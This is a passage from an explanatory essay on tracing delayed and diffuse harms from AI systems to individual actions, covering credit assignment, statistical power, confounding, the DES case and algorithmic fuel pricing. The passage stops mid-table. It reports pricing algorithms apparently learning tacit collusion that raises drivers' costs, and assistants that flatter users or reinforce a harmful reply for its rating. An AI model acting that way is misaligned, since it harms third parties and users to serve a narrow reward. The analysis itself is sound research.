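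*Branching* is closer to an experiment. VinePPO, a branching method for reasoning tasks, stops at intermediate points in an answer, generates several new continuations from each, and averages their final scores. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step but only 3 of 8 succeed from just after it, the step probably reduced the chance of success. Each extra branch takes computing time, which adds up over thousands of tokens.

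For an agent, the trainer must also restore the outside world to its earlier state. Resetting a software sandbox takes seconds to minutes, according to Zhang. A live web page may have changed in the meantime. In the cough example, a developer could regenerate the reply but could not replay the patient's week to see who would have been infected.

Hindsight methods avoid rerunning anything. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, wait until an attempt has ended and then ask how likely the model was to take each of its actions, once with the original context and once with the final result added. If knowing the result makes an action look more plausible than before, the action gets more weight. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for that weight, $T_i$ for the number of steps in attempt $i$ and $R_i$ for its final reward, the return for step $t$ becomes

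$$Q^{H}_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t}\, \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

They report 96.4% success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though most of the comparison scores come from other papers. They describe the weights as a measure of relevance, not of causal contribution. Zhang makes a similar point about hindsight critics in general, that knowing how an attempt ended is not enough to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

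The model can also pick out the important steps itself. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns that produced key evidence. Because the agent could cite everything, the method checks its citations against other attempts at the same question. Turns cited only in successes get extra credit, and turns cited only in failures can get extra blame. On a set of hard research questions, this beat the strongest rival training method by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one. The method assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, the condition Minsky thought would rarely hold in systems that solve problems well.

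All of these methods start from a final reward. In the last formula, $R_i = 0$ gives zero at every step, whatever the weights are. GiGPO and VinePPO compare returns, and Yin and colleagues rescale an advantage that comes from a single success-or-failure score. Zhang lists tasks whose reward is subjective or "delayed indefinitely" among the field's open problems, and reports that researchers have tested current methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns.

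Better credit assignment could even make things worse for third parties, because it would help a system learn faster from a reward that leaves out harm to them. The cough assistant's final reward is the user's thumbs-up. A precise method would identify the sentence that led to it, quite possibly the one suggesting antibiotics, and reinforce that sentence more strongly than GRPO would.

### After the model has been replaced

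A harm that takes three years to appear will often appear after the model that contributed to it has been replaced. OpenAI reportedly planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after releasing it on 23 April, while keeping it available to software developers. By the time the harm appeared, correcting the old model would help few users, if any, so the correction would have to be made to a successor.

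A small version of this problem already arises within a single training run. To save time, many systems generate new attempts while they are still updating the model, so the policy has often changed by the time the credit is ready. One correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies the credit for an old action by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the old model gave a reply half the time and the new one would give it 5% of the time, the old result counts a tenth as much. This works when the two models are close. The weight for a whole reply is the product of each token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, so small differences multiply. If the new model is 5% less likely to write each of 200 tokens, the result counts about 0.004% as much. If it is 5% more likely to write each one, the result counts about 17,000 times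 as much. A few old replies would then dominate the update.

Values also depend on the policy. An action's value is its expected return if the same policy continues afterwards, an assumption that fails when the policy is replaced. A needless course of antibiotics in 2026 might do more or less harm depending on whether later assistants encouraged or discouraged such courses. Researchers have built value estimators that take a description of the policy as an input, so the estimate changes when the policy does. Pignatelli and colleagues note that this requires representing the policy in a form that a network can process. Representing a large language model this way would be difficult.

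More practically, the developer could train a reward model on any model's old conversations and their eventual outcomes, then use it to score the successor's replies. This method wouldn't need the old policy's probabilities. It would need the full context of each conversation, examples of different replies in similar situations, and some reason to think that those replies still had the same effects. Doctors may have become stricter in three years, or bacteria more resistant. Even if those requirements were met, the old records might not show whether a reply helped or hurt, as Zhang's result on hidden conditions implies.

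The records would also have to link a conversation to the people it harmed. A developer can keep a user's chat history for three years if the law and the user allow it. But the stranger with the infection has no account, and the stranger's hospital notes don't show which conversation, if any, played a part.

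## Detecting harm spread thinly over many people

A developer who cannot link any one infection to a conversation could still compare groups. If people exposed to the effects of an assistant's advice fall ill more often than similar people who were not, the difference measures the harm. But this comparison can miss a harm that is very large in total if it is spread thinly over enough people.

Suppose an assistant does a total harm $H$, spread evenly over $N$ people, and researchers compare them with $N$ unexposed people. Each exposed person loses $H/N$. People's outcomes also vary for many other reasons, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ describes how much. The difference between the two group averages therefore has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$. Dividing the harm per person by the standard error gives the strength of the signal:

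$$\frac{H/N}{\sigma\sqrt{2/N}} = \frac{H}{\sigma\sqrt{2N}}$$

Take a total harm of 1,000 days of illness, in a population where the number of sick days has a standard deviation of 1.

| People exposed | Harm per person | Signal, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 71 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 days | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 days | 0.71 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001 days | 0.07 |

The total harm is the same in every row. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it is at least about 2 standard errors. With 10,000 people exposed, they would almost certainly detect this harm. With a million exposed, each person loses about a minute and a half, and the study would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a significant result. About a quarter of the time, the exposed group would look healthier than the other group, and a developer who turned that estimate into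 a reward would train the assistant to do more of the harm.

Larger studies are better at detecting harm when the effect on each person stays the same. Here the total harm stays the same, so a hundredfold increase in $N$ cuts the harm per person by a factor of 100 but the standard error only by a factor of 10, which makes the harm harder to detect.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers planning an experiment usually work out the sample size in advance. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing*, a 2023 paper on online experiments, gives a widely used rule for the number of people in each group:

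$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference between the groups' averages. The 16 comes from choosing a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect when there is one. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) points out.

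Detecting an effect of $0.001\sigma$ requires 16 million people per group. In the example only a million people were exposed, so even a study that included all of them would be far too small. Enlarging the unexposed group without limit would raise the signal only from 0.7 to 1 standard error.

Putting $H/N$ into the rule in place of $\delta$ shows how thinly a harm can spread before it disappears. With equal groups, the study has an 80% chance of success only if

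$$N \le \frac{H^2}{16\sigma^2}$$

To be detected reliably, a harm spread over $N$ people has to total at least $4\sigma\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of days of illness per person. If $\sigma$ is one day, a harm of 1,000 days can be detected reliably only if it is spread over at most 62,500 people. If 100 million people were exposed, a harm of less than 40,000 days would probably be too small to find reliably, even with perfect records of everybody.

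Better measurement can make the harm easier to detect. If researchers know how often each person was ill last year, they can subtract the predictable part of the variation, and halving $\sigma$ helps as much as quadrupling the sample. But some of the variation is due to chance and can't be predicted from any record.

### Advertising as a test case

Advertisers have the same statistical problem when they measure an effect they are trying to produce. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages that had spent $2.8 million on the advertising. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment, the range of plausible returns given the data, was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that a campaign's result was somewhere between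 a loss of half its cost and a profit of half its cost.

Purchases vary widely from person to person. In the working-paper version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), a typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per customer and had to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. Average sales over the period were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the rule of 16, a study would need about 735,000 people per group just to distinguish that 35-cent increase from no effect.

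Telling a good campaign from a poor one is harder. Only 3 of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish reliably between a 50% return and breaking even. None was large enough to do the same for a 10% return, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising. They think firms are under little pressure to find the right level because the feedback is weak.

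The researchers could randomly choose who saw the advertisements, track the same people's purchases and, in the median campaign, finish within two weeks. These conditions made a small effect easier to find, and someone looking for extra antibiotic resistance among strangers would have none of them.

### Why eight cases exposed DES

Yet researchers have traced the causes of some harms that appeared very late, in people who had no say in the original decision. Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971, mainly to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, studies in the 1950s had already shown that it didn't work. Its most notorious harm appeared in the daughters of women who took it, about two decades after the prescription.

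Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Arthur Herbst, one of the doctors, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people". According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken the drug DES, which led the other doctors to ask their patients about it.

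In 1971, Herbst and his colleagues Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer published a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease and look back for what they have in common. There were eight patients, aged 15 to 22. According to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, the researchers matched each patient with four women without the cancer, born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

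Chance is a poor explanation for that pattern. In seven of the matched groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that mother would be the patient's mother one time in five, and the chance of her being the patient's mother in all seven groups would be one in $5^7$, or one in 78,125.

Herbst and his colleagues were still cautious. Another Boston hospital had records of 675 patients treated with DES, but the researchers could find only one such cancer among young women born there between 1946 and 1951. They called for more data but advised against giving DES to pregnant women. The Food and Drug Administration gave doctors the same advice later that year.

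Later research put the risk for exposed daughters at about 40 times that of other women, although only about 1 in 1,000 developed the cancer. This implies a background risk of roughly 1 in 40,000, so the drug caused about 39 of every 40 cases among exposed women. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. A background rate near zero therefore also makes $\sigma$ very small, which left almost no ordinary variation to hide the extra cases. Starting from the patients made it possible to detect the link with eight of them, whereas a study following women forwards from birth would have needed roughly 9,000 in each group.

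### The same number of cancers, hidden in a common one

Suppose DES had instead given the same 1 in 1,000 daughters a cancer that 10% of women get anyway. The rate among exposed women would have risen from 10% to 10.1%, and the drug would have caused only about one in 101 of their cancers. No doctor would have found these patients unusual. If 3% of all mothers had taken DES, about 3.03% of the patients' mothers would have taken it, a difference far too small to detect with eight cases.

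The number of women harmed would have been the same as before, but a study following them forwards in time would have needed about 1.4 million women in each group. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that doctors prescribed DES to between 2 and 4 million pregnant women. About half the babies would have been girls, so the study would have needed most of the exposed daughters in the country, or more than there were.

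Breast cancer is a fairly close real example of this case. *State of the evidence 2017* (2017), a review of breast cancer and the environment, cites a follow-up in which DES daughters over 40 had 1.82 times the rate of unexposed women, with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 3.18. A later analysis, *Prenatal diethylstilbestrol exposure and cancer risk in women* (2017), found a ratio of 1.05 for breast cancer, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.41, which is compatible with anything from a 21% reduction to a 41% increase. The same group of 4,822 exposed women had 4 cases of the rare cancer where researchers expected 0.15. That was enough to confirm that DES causes the rare cancer, but its effect on breast cancer is still in doubt after decades of follow-up.

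An AI system that caused a new and distinctive kind of injury might be detected from a handful of cases, but one that slightly increased ordinary infections, debts or quarrels would be much harder to detect.

### When every reply looks acceptable

Checking the system's outputs may not reveal such harm either. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that individually acceptable outputs can together lead to severe harm. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may confirm the same story until the user struggles to consider other explanations.

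There are three proposed reasons why harm spread thinly over many people gets less attention than a catastrophe or a single dangerous answer. It involves no striking event and no single reply to inspect. Its causes are hard to separate, because a user's isolation may be the reason they use the assistant rather than a result of using it. Measuring it also requires choosing what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, whereas an output test usually has a clear target.

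Li and colleagues stress that these difficulties are "not evidence that the risk is absent", but they don't treat them as evidence that it is present either. People often use an assistant because they want to change, and long or repeated use can help them. Anyone who claims harm has to specify a bad outcome and test whether the AI contributed to it. The same caution applies to the million people who each lost a minute and a half. A study that finds no effect there has not shown that the harm is zero, since its confidence interval would extend about 2,800 days either side of the estimated total. The interval would be just as wide if the assistant had done no harm, so its width is not evidence of harm either.

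This argument comes from a position paper, and the human evidence it cites is mixed. In one study, three weeks of repeated interaction with sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. A four-week trial of chatbot use found no significant effects from the conditions it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial didn't randomise how much people used it.

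Repeated use can make harm to a user easier to detect, if somebody follows the user for long enough. If one user receives 100 small harms of $0.001\sigma$ each and they simply add up, that user ends up $0.1\sigma$ worse off. A study that followed such users could detect the effect with 1,600 people per group. If 100 different strangers receive one such harm each, a study would still need 16 million people per group.

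Harm may also be uneven. If the 1,000 days of illness all fell on 10,000 people among the million, a study of those 10,000 would have a signal of 7 standard errors, but the researchers would have to know which people to study. Testing 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if the assistant were harmless.

### Millions of users, but no strangers

AI providers have far more people to study than a hospital does. A provider with 100 million users could randomly assign half to a new version of its model and half to the old one. This would easily meet a requirement of sixteen million people per group and, by the rule of 16, let the provider detect a difference of less than $0.0006\sigma$ in anything it recorded about them. For effects on users, this is a good answer to much of the pessimism above, though the advertising experiments show that even millions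 of people may be too few when the outcome is noisy enough.

A large user base helps much less in detecting effects on strangers, because neither the provider's accounts nor hospital notes show which strangers were exposed to the consequences of a reply. DES patients could at least ask their mothers which drugs the mothers had taken, but a stranger can't recall a conversation they weren't part of.

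The provider could use public health records to compare places where many people used the new version with places where few did. Most people in those records would have had no contact with the harm, which would shrink the measured difference. Bacteria also spread between places, so the two groups would not stay separate. If only one person in ten in the supposedly exposed group had been exposed, the average difference would shrink to a tenth and the required sample would grow a hundredfold. Detecting an effect of $0.001\sigma$ would then require 1.6 billion people in each group.

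Dilution affected even the search for DES cancers. White and colleagues used registries covering 91.4% of the American population, but the registries didn't show whose mothers had taken the drug. The researchers had to treat every woman born from 1947 to 1971 as potentially exposed. At ages 40 to 44 they counted 135 cases where they expected about 39. That is 3.4 times as many, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 28.5, so even with data on nearly the whole country they could not rule out the possibility of no increase.

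## Separating an AI system's effect from other causes

More data reduces noise, the chance variation that hid small harms in the earlier examples, but it doesn't correct for a *confounder*, another cause that affects both the action and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them.

Suppose the assistant's advice has no effect on antibiotic resistance, and a researcher compares regions where many people use it with regions where few do. In regions with older, sicker people who have taken a lot of antibiotics over the years, 20% of bacterial infections are resistant. In healthier regions, 10% are. Sick people ask more questions about their health, so sicker regions make up 80% of the high-use group and 20% of the low-use group. Average resistance is then 18% where use is high and 12% where it is low, so the assistant appears to have raised resistance by six percentage points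 even though it had no effect.

With 50 regions, the researcher's confidence interval might run from 2 to 10 points. With 5,000 regions, it would run from 5.6 to 6.4, which looks far more convincing even though the estimate of 6 points is just as wrong.

Confounding can also hide a real harm. If people in the healthier regions used the assistant more, the six points would have the opposite sign. An assistant that raised resistance by 2 points would then appear to lower it by 4.

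Comparing sicker regions only with other sicker regions, and healthier with healthier, removes the false effect completely in this example. Zhang notes that comparisons based on past records generally need two conditions. *Conditional exchangeability* means that, among cases that look the same in the records, the choice of action is unrelated to how either action would have turned out. *Positivity* means that each kind of case includes some examples of both actions. Researchers can check positivity by counting cases, but they can't check exchangeability that way because it depends on factors missing from the records, such as local farming practices or the habits of the region's doctors.

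### Running the same moment twice

Software offers a way round this that needs no list of confounders, because a trainer can branch from a saved state and compare two actions. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang defines the action's effect as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\right]$$

where $z$ is the complete state before the action, $a$ is the action the system took, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated set. The two runs that follow are $\tau^{a}$ and $\tau^{a'}$, and $R$ is the reward that each one earns. Zhang proves that the average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of this effect. Both runs must start from the same state and share the same later policy, stopping point, scoring method and rules for randomness.

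Suppose a coding agent edits a file at step 12. To estimate the edit's effect, the trainer restores the machine to its state after step 11, then runs the agent 20 times with the edit and 20 times with an alternative. If 15 runs with the edit pass the tests and 9 with the alternative do, the edit raises the pass rate by an estimated 30 percentage points. A faulty library or an oddly worded task can't explain the difference, because it was present in both sets of runs. Chance still could, since the standard error is about 15 points, but the trainer can reduce that error by doing more runs.

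The trainer has to restore the model as well as the outside world. Feeding a language model the same text again does not necessarily recreate its internal memory or the state of its random-number generator. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much they differ anyway.

The estimate also covers only the reward and the stopping point that the trainer chose. Replaying the cough conversation with two different replies could give an excellent estimate of their effect on the user's rating. A trainer can restore a code repository or a chess position, but would have to return a whole city to its earlier state to measure the replies' effect on infections. A simulated city would allow replays, although Zhang classes such estimates as relative to the simulation until someone has checked them against a real city.

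### One set of records, two opposite effects

Zhang's proof that records alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt needs only a hidden coin toss.

A hypothetical doctor prescribes antibiotics to the half of patients whose lungs crackle under the stethoscope, but writes only "cough" in every patient's notes. Every patient recovers. In symbols, the hidden condition $Z$ is a fair coin, the action $A$ always equals $Z$, and the observed reward is always 1.

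To find the drug's effect, a researcher would need to know how each patient would have fared under the other choice. Nobody observed those outcomes, so there is more than one way to fill them in. In the table, 1 means recovery, 0 means no recovery, and italics mark the unobserved outcomes.

| | Crackling lungs: with drug / without | Clear lungs: with drug / without | Average effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
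| World one | 1 / *0* | *1* / 1 | (1 + 0) / 2 = +½ |
| World two | 1 / *1* | *0* / 1 | (0 − 1) / 2 = −½ |

In world one, the drug saves the patients with crackling lungs and would not have harmed the others. In world two, the patients with crackling lungs would have recovered anyway, and the drug would have harmed everyone else. The doctor's notes are identical in both worlds, so notes on a million more patients would not help tell the worlds apart. The notes limit the effect to between minus one half and plus one half, a range that includes zero.

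Finding the stethoscope readings later wouldn't settle the matter. Positivity fails completely because every patient with crackling lungs received the drug and no patient with clear lungs did. Real doctors are less consistent, which gives researchers something to compare. But an assistant's logs can also lack information that a reply depended on, such as a photograph of the user's throat that the developer did not keep.

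Ethics aside, the researcher could tell the two worlds apart by tossing a real coin to decide who gets the drug. Half the patients without the drug would then fail to recover in world one, and half the patients with it would fail to recover in world two. The researcher would not need to know about the crackling.

### Why the usual experiment misses strangers

A randomised experiment works for the same reason. A coin toss is unrelated to anyone's age, health or neighbourhood, so two large groups chosen by coin toss differ only by chance and by the treatment.

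The method assumes that giving a new feature to one person leaves everyone else's outcome alone. *Interference* is the case in which treating one person changes the outcome of another, and harm to a stranger is exactly that. Suppose the feature gives its user a benefit $b$ and spreads harm evenly over the whole population, in proportion to the share $p$ of people who have it. Person $i$'s outcome is

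$$Y_i = \mu + bA_i - hp$$

where $\mu$ is the starting level, $A_i$ is 1 if the person has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the harm to each person if everyone has it. People with the feature average $\mu + b - hp$ and people without it average $\mu - hp$. The difference is $b$. The harm cancels, just as the national resistance rate cancelled when it entered the rewards of all four cough replies.

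With a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0.4, the experiment would show a gain of 0.3, but launching the feature for everyone would leave the average person 0.1 worse off. Testing it on 100 million users would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

Sellers in the same market also affect one another's prices. WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) describes research led by the economist Alexander MacKay, in which one company's fast-reacting pricing algorithm could lead its competitors to raise their prices. Someone who compared the company with those competitors might see that they were all charging more and wrongly conclude that the algorithm had no effect.

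### Randomising whole towns

The remedy is to randomise larger units, such as towns, markets or social networks, so that most people who affect one another get the same treatment (*cluster randomisation*). If resistant bacteria spread mainly within a town, the harm to strangers will appear as a difference between towns with the feature and towns without it.

Researchers can also use this design to measure harm to strangers separately from benefit to users. A provider could offer the feature to half the people in some towns and to nobody in others, and researchers could then compare people without accounts across the two groups of towns. With the numbers above, those people would be 0.2 worse off in the towns that had the feature.

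The cost is a much larger sample. People in the same town share doctors, hospitals and winters, so each additional resident adds less information than a person from somewhere new. If $r$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between towns, and each town contributes $m$ people, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\,r$$

Detecting an effect of 0.001 standard deviations takes 16 million people per group if their outcomes are independent. If only a thousandth of the variation in outcomes lies between towns of 10,000 people, each group would need about 11 times as many people, or 176 million in roughly 17,600 towns. If the same share lies between cities of a million, each group would need about 16,000 cities, with a combined population twice the world's.

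Many small towns are therefore better than a few big cities, but bacteria cross the boundary of a small town more easily. Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer towns. By the same formula, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would need only about seven towns of 10,000 people per group, though a cautious researcher would want more in case one had an unusual year.

### Petrol prices in Germany

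When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes compare those who adopted an AI system with those who didn't. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations use such software to increase their profits. Drivers are third parties, and few would notice an extra cent per litre.

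Because the software companies and their customers are secretive, the economists had to infer which stations had adopted the software. German stations must report each price change within a minute, and the reports are public. According to a summary by two of the four economists (Clark and Ershov, 2023), the team tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in crude oil prices and in the local weather. A statistical test found the week in which each of these behaviors changed most sharply. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

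Confounding was a serious problem. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that adopting stations tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. A regression that assumed stations' decisions to adopt were unrelated to local conditions found a negligible effect on margins (the pre-tax price minus the wholesale cost).

They therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes an action more likely but has no other link to the outcome. Their instrument was the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software. When a head office helps its stations install new software, each station becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Using only the adoption explained by this share, they estimated in the draft that margins rose by about 9%. Clark and Ershov give roughly 15% for the later version.

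The instrument would give biased estimates if brands changed their pricing strategy in other ways when they promoted the software. It is reassuring that Assad and colleagues found similar, somewhat larger effects when they instead used local broadband quality, which head offices don't control.

The effect depended on the competition. The 2021 draft reported these changes in average margins:

| Market | Change after adoption |
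|---|---|
| Station with no competitor in its postcode | No statistically significant change |
| Station with at least one competitor | +0.9 cents per litre (about 11%) |
| Two-station market, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station market, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

If the software raised margins merely by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at isolated stations too. The estimated increase at those stations was 0.3 cents, but with a standard error of 0.5 it is compatible with the 0.9 cents found elsewhere, so it is weak evidence against that explanation. The comparison within two-station markets is stronger evidence, and the published version extends it to three-station markets. Margins rose only if every station in the market adopted the software.

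This is another example of interference. In those markets, the harm appeared only when every station used the software. That left no station without it to compare against, so the economists had to compare whole markets with one another.

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so an evaluation that stopped after six months would probably have missed the increase. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms were learning to avoid competition, because such learning can take a long time in simulations. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise, so a station that cut its price no longer won customers for long.

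I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effect — *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*

A 2025 report gives 28% for two-station markets, a figure from a 2020 draft. The 38% in the 2021 draft is based on roughly 100 markets in which both stations adopted. Nobody confirmed that any particular station used AI. The software company a2i Systems told the economists that it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had described its product as available there.

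Even so, the study used observational data to detect a harm spread thinly across third parties. This was possible because the harm was in the price, which every station had to publish, and because some markets adopted the system while others did not.

### Evidence since the German study

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on detailed Swedish data on which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed prices much more often after adopting it. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak.

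This is compatible with the German result, which depended on all the stations in a small market adopting, but it raises a doubt about how the German team identified adopters. Friberg found that simpler, rule-based algorithms were widespread and that algorithms reacted to price cuts faster than people did, so some of the German "AI adopters" may have been using these simpler algorithms.

Evidence from other markets is mixed on whether every seller must adopt pricing technology for prices to rise. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. It also cites Musolff's study of Amazon, which found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

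WTOP's *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports on a proposed class action against station operators, including Marathon and Circle K, over their use of software from Kalibrate, a British company. The plaintiffs cite research that found average increases of about 6 cents per gallon, and as much as 30 cents where many stations used such software. At 6 cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year would lose $30. The plaintiffs estimate that each one-cent increase costs California's drivers a combined $134 million a year.

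These are allegations, and Kalibrate said in a statement carried by Consumer Watchdog that its technology is lawful. The plaintiffs say that stations gave Kalibrate sensitive data on their costs and sales, which is different from algorithms learning separately to avoid competition. Clark and Ershov could not observe whether neighbouring German stations used the same software. If the companies in the California case have to hand over documents, the plaintiffs could obtain a list of which stations used the software and from what date, which the German study lacked.

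## Working out what one action contributed

In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were *associated* with bacterial drug resistance, and that 1.14 million of these were *attributable* to it. Both totals come from the same data, and they differ because each compares the real year with a different hypothetical one.

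For the attributable deaths, the imaginary year is one in which people catch the same infections but the bacteria respond to the drugs. For the associated deaths, it is one in which the resistant infections never happen. An 80-year-old who dies of resistant pneumonia would have lived without the pneumonia, but she might well have died of it even if the drugs had worked. About 24% of the associated deaths would not have happened if the bacteria had responded to the drugs.

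The two calculations share most of their steps. According to *The burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance*, a regional analysis that draws on the same study, the attributable total takes account of how much resistance raises the risk of death, while the associated total uses only how common resistance is. The associated total therefore includes many deaths with other causes. Laxminarayan, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting the 2024 UN General Assembly declaration targets on antimicrobial resistance*, note that a substantial portion of those patients never received the correct antibiotic, because of misdiagnosis, shortages or cost.

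These still appear to be the latest global figures. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques : l'OMS alerte sur un risque de 39 millions de morts* (2026) reports that the WHO relied on the same study, whose data end in 2021, for a warning it issued that November.

Both totals are valid. One estimates what resistance adds to the danger of infection, and the other estimates how many people would live if nobody caught a resistant infection. A developer who wants to correct an assistant needs to know what one reply contributed, which also depends on what that reply is compared with.

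### Four ways to divide one outbreak

Suppose an outbreak of resistant infections follows whenever assistants in a region give at least 100 careless replies about antibiotics in one winter. The outbreak causes 1,000 days of illness, no matter how many replies there are beyond 100. This winter, assistants gave 1,000 careless replies. Real resistance doesn't have such a sharp threshold, but the example makes it easy to see where the rules give different results.

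The simplest rule removes one action and asks what changes. In multi-agent learning, where several systems learn at once, researchers call this a *difference reward*:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the score for the whole system, $z$ is what everyone did, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. Removing any one of the 1,000 careless replies would have left 999 and the same outbreak, so the rule penalises none of them. If there had been exactly 100, removing any one would have prevented the outbreak. Each reply would then get a penalty of 1,000 days, for a total of 100,000 days of blame for 1,000 days of illness.

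The rule is popular because the second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change in its action that improves $D_i$ improves the overall score by the same amount. Subtracting that term also cancels much of the noise from other agents. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes an early simulation in which 168 agents each chose a night to go out. Agents that received the whole group's score learned slowly because so many others affected it. A difference reward, which the researchers called the "Wonderful Life" reward, worked about as well regardless of the number of agents.

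The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an action's effect over every order in which the actions could have arrived:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all the actions, $S$ is a set that could have come before action $i$, and $v$ is the outcome that a set of actions produces. In the example, the outbreak begins with the hundredth careless reply. Each of the 1,000 replies is equally likely to be the hundredth, so each gets a penalty of one day. With only 100 replies, each would get ten days. The penalties always add up to the total harm. Market-share liability, in which courts divide damages among manufacturers according to their sales, is similar.

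Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a *degree of responsibility*. They count the smallest number of other things, $k$, that would have to change before the action made all the difference, and assign it

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Their example is an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters bears full responsibility, a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, and in the 11–0 vote they total 11/6. In the outbreak, 900 other careless replies would have to disappear before any given reply was decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/901.

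The *probability of causation* starts from a person who has been exposed to something and then harmed. If $RR$ is the relative risk, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, then the probability that the exposure caused the harm is

$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

The probability that an exposure caused an exposed person's illness can be calculated as (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. It is 50% when the relative risk is 2 and about 2% when the relative risk is 1.02. The same formula, with a relative risk of 40, gives the estimate that DES caused 39 of every 40 rare cancers among exposed daughters. The formula assumes that no confounder distorts the relative risk and that the exposure never protects anyone. If the exposure protects some people, the true probability can be higher.

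Suppose 1,000 people exposed to the effects of careless advice have resistant infections, and their relative risk is 1.02. The advice caused about 20 of the infections, but nobody can say which 20. A penalty of 0.02 for each of the 1,000 infections would still give roughly the right total penalty.

The probability that careless replies caused the outbreak depends on whether the exposure is one reply or all 1,000. The risk would have been the same with 999, so the probability that any particular reply caused the outbreak is zero. The probability that all of them together caused it is 1, because there would have been no outbreak without them.

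The table multiplies the last two measures by the 1,000 days of illness to turn them into penalties.

| Rule | What the developer must know | Penalty per reply if 100 are careless | Penalty per reply if 1,000 are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
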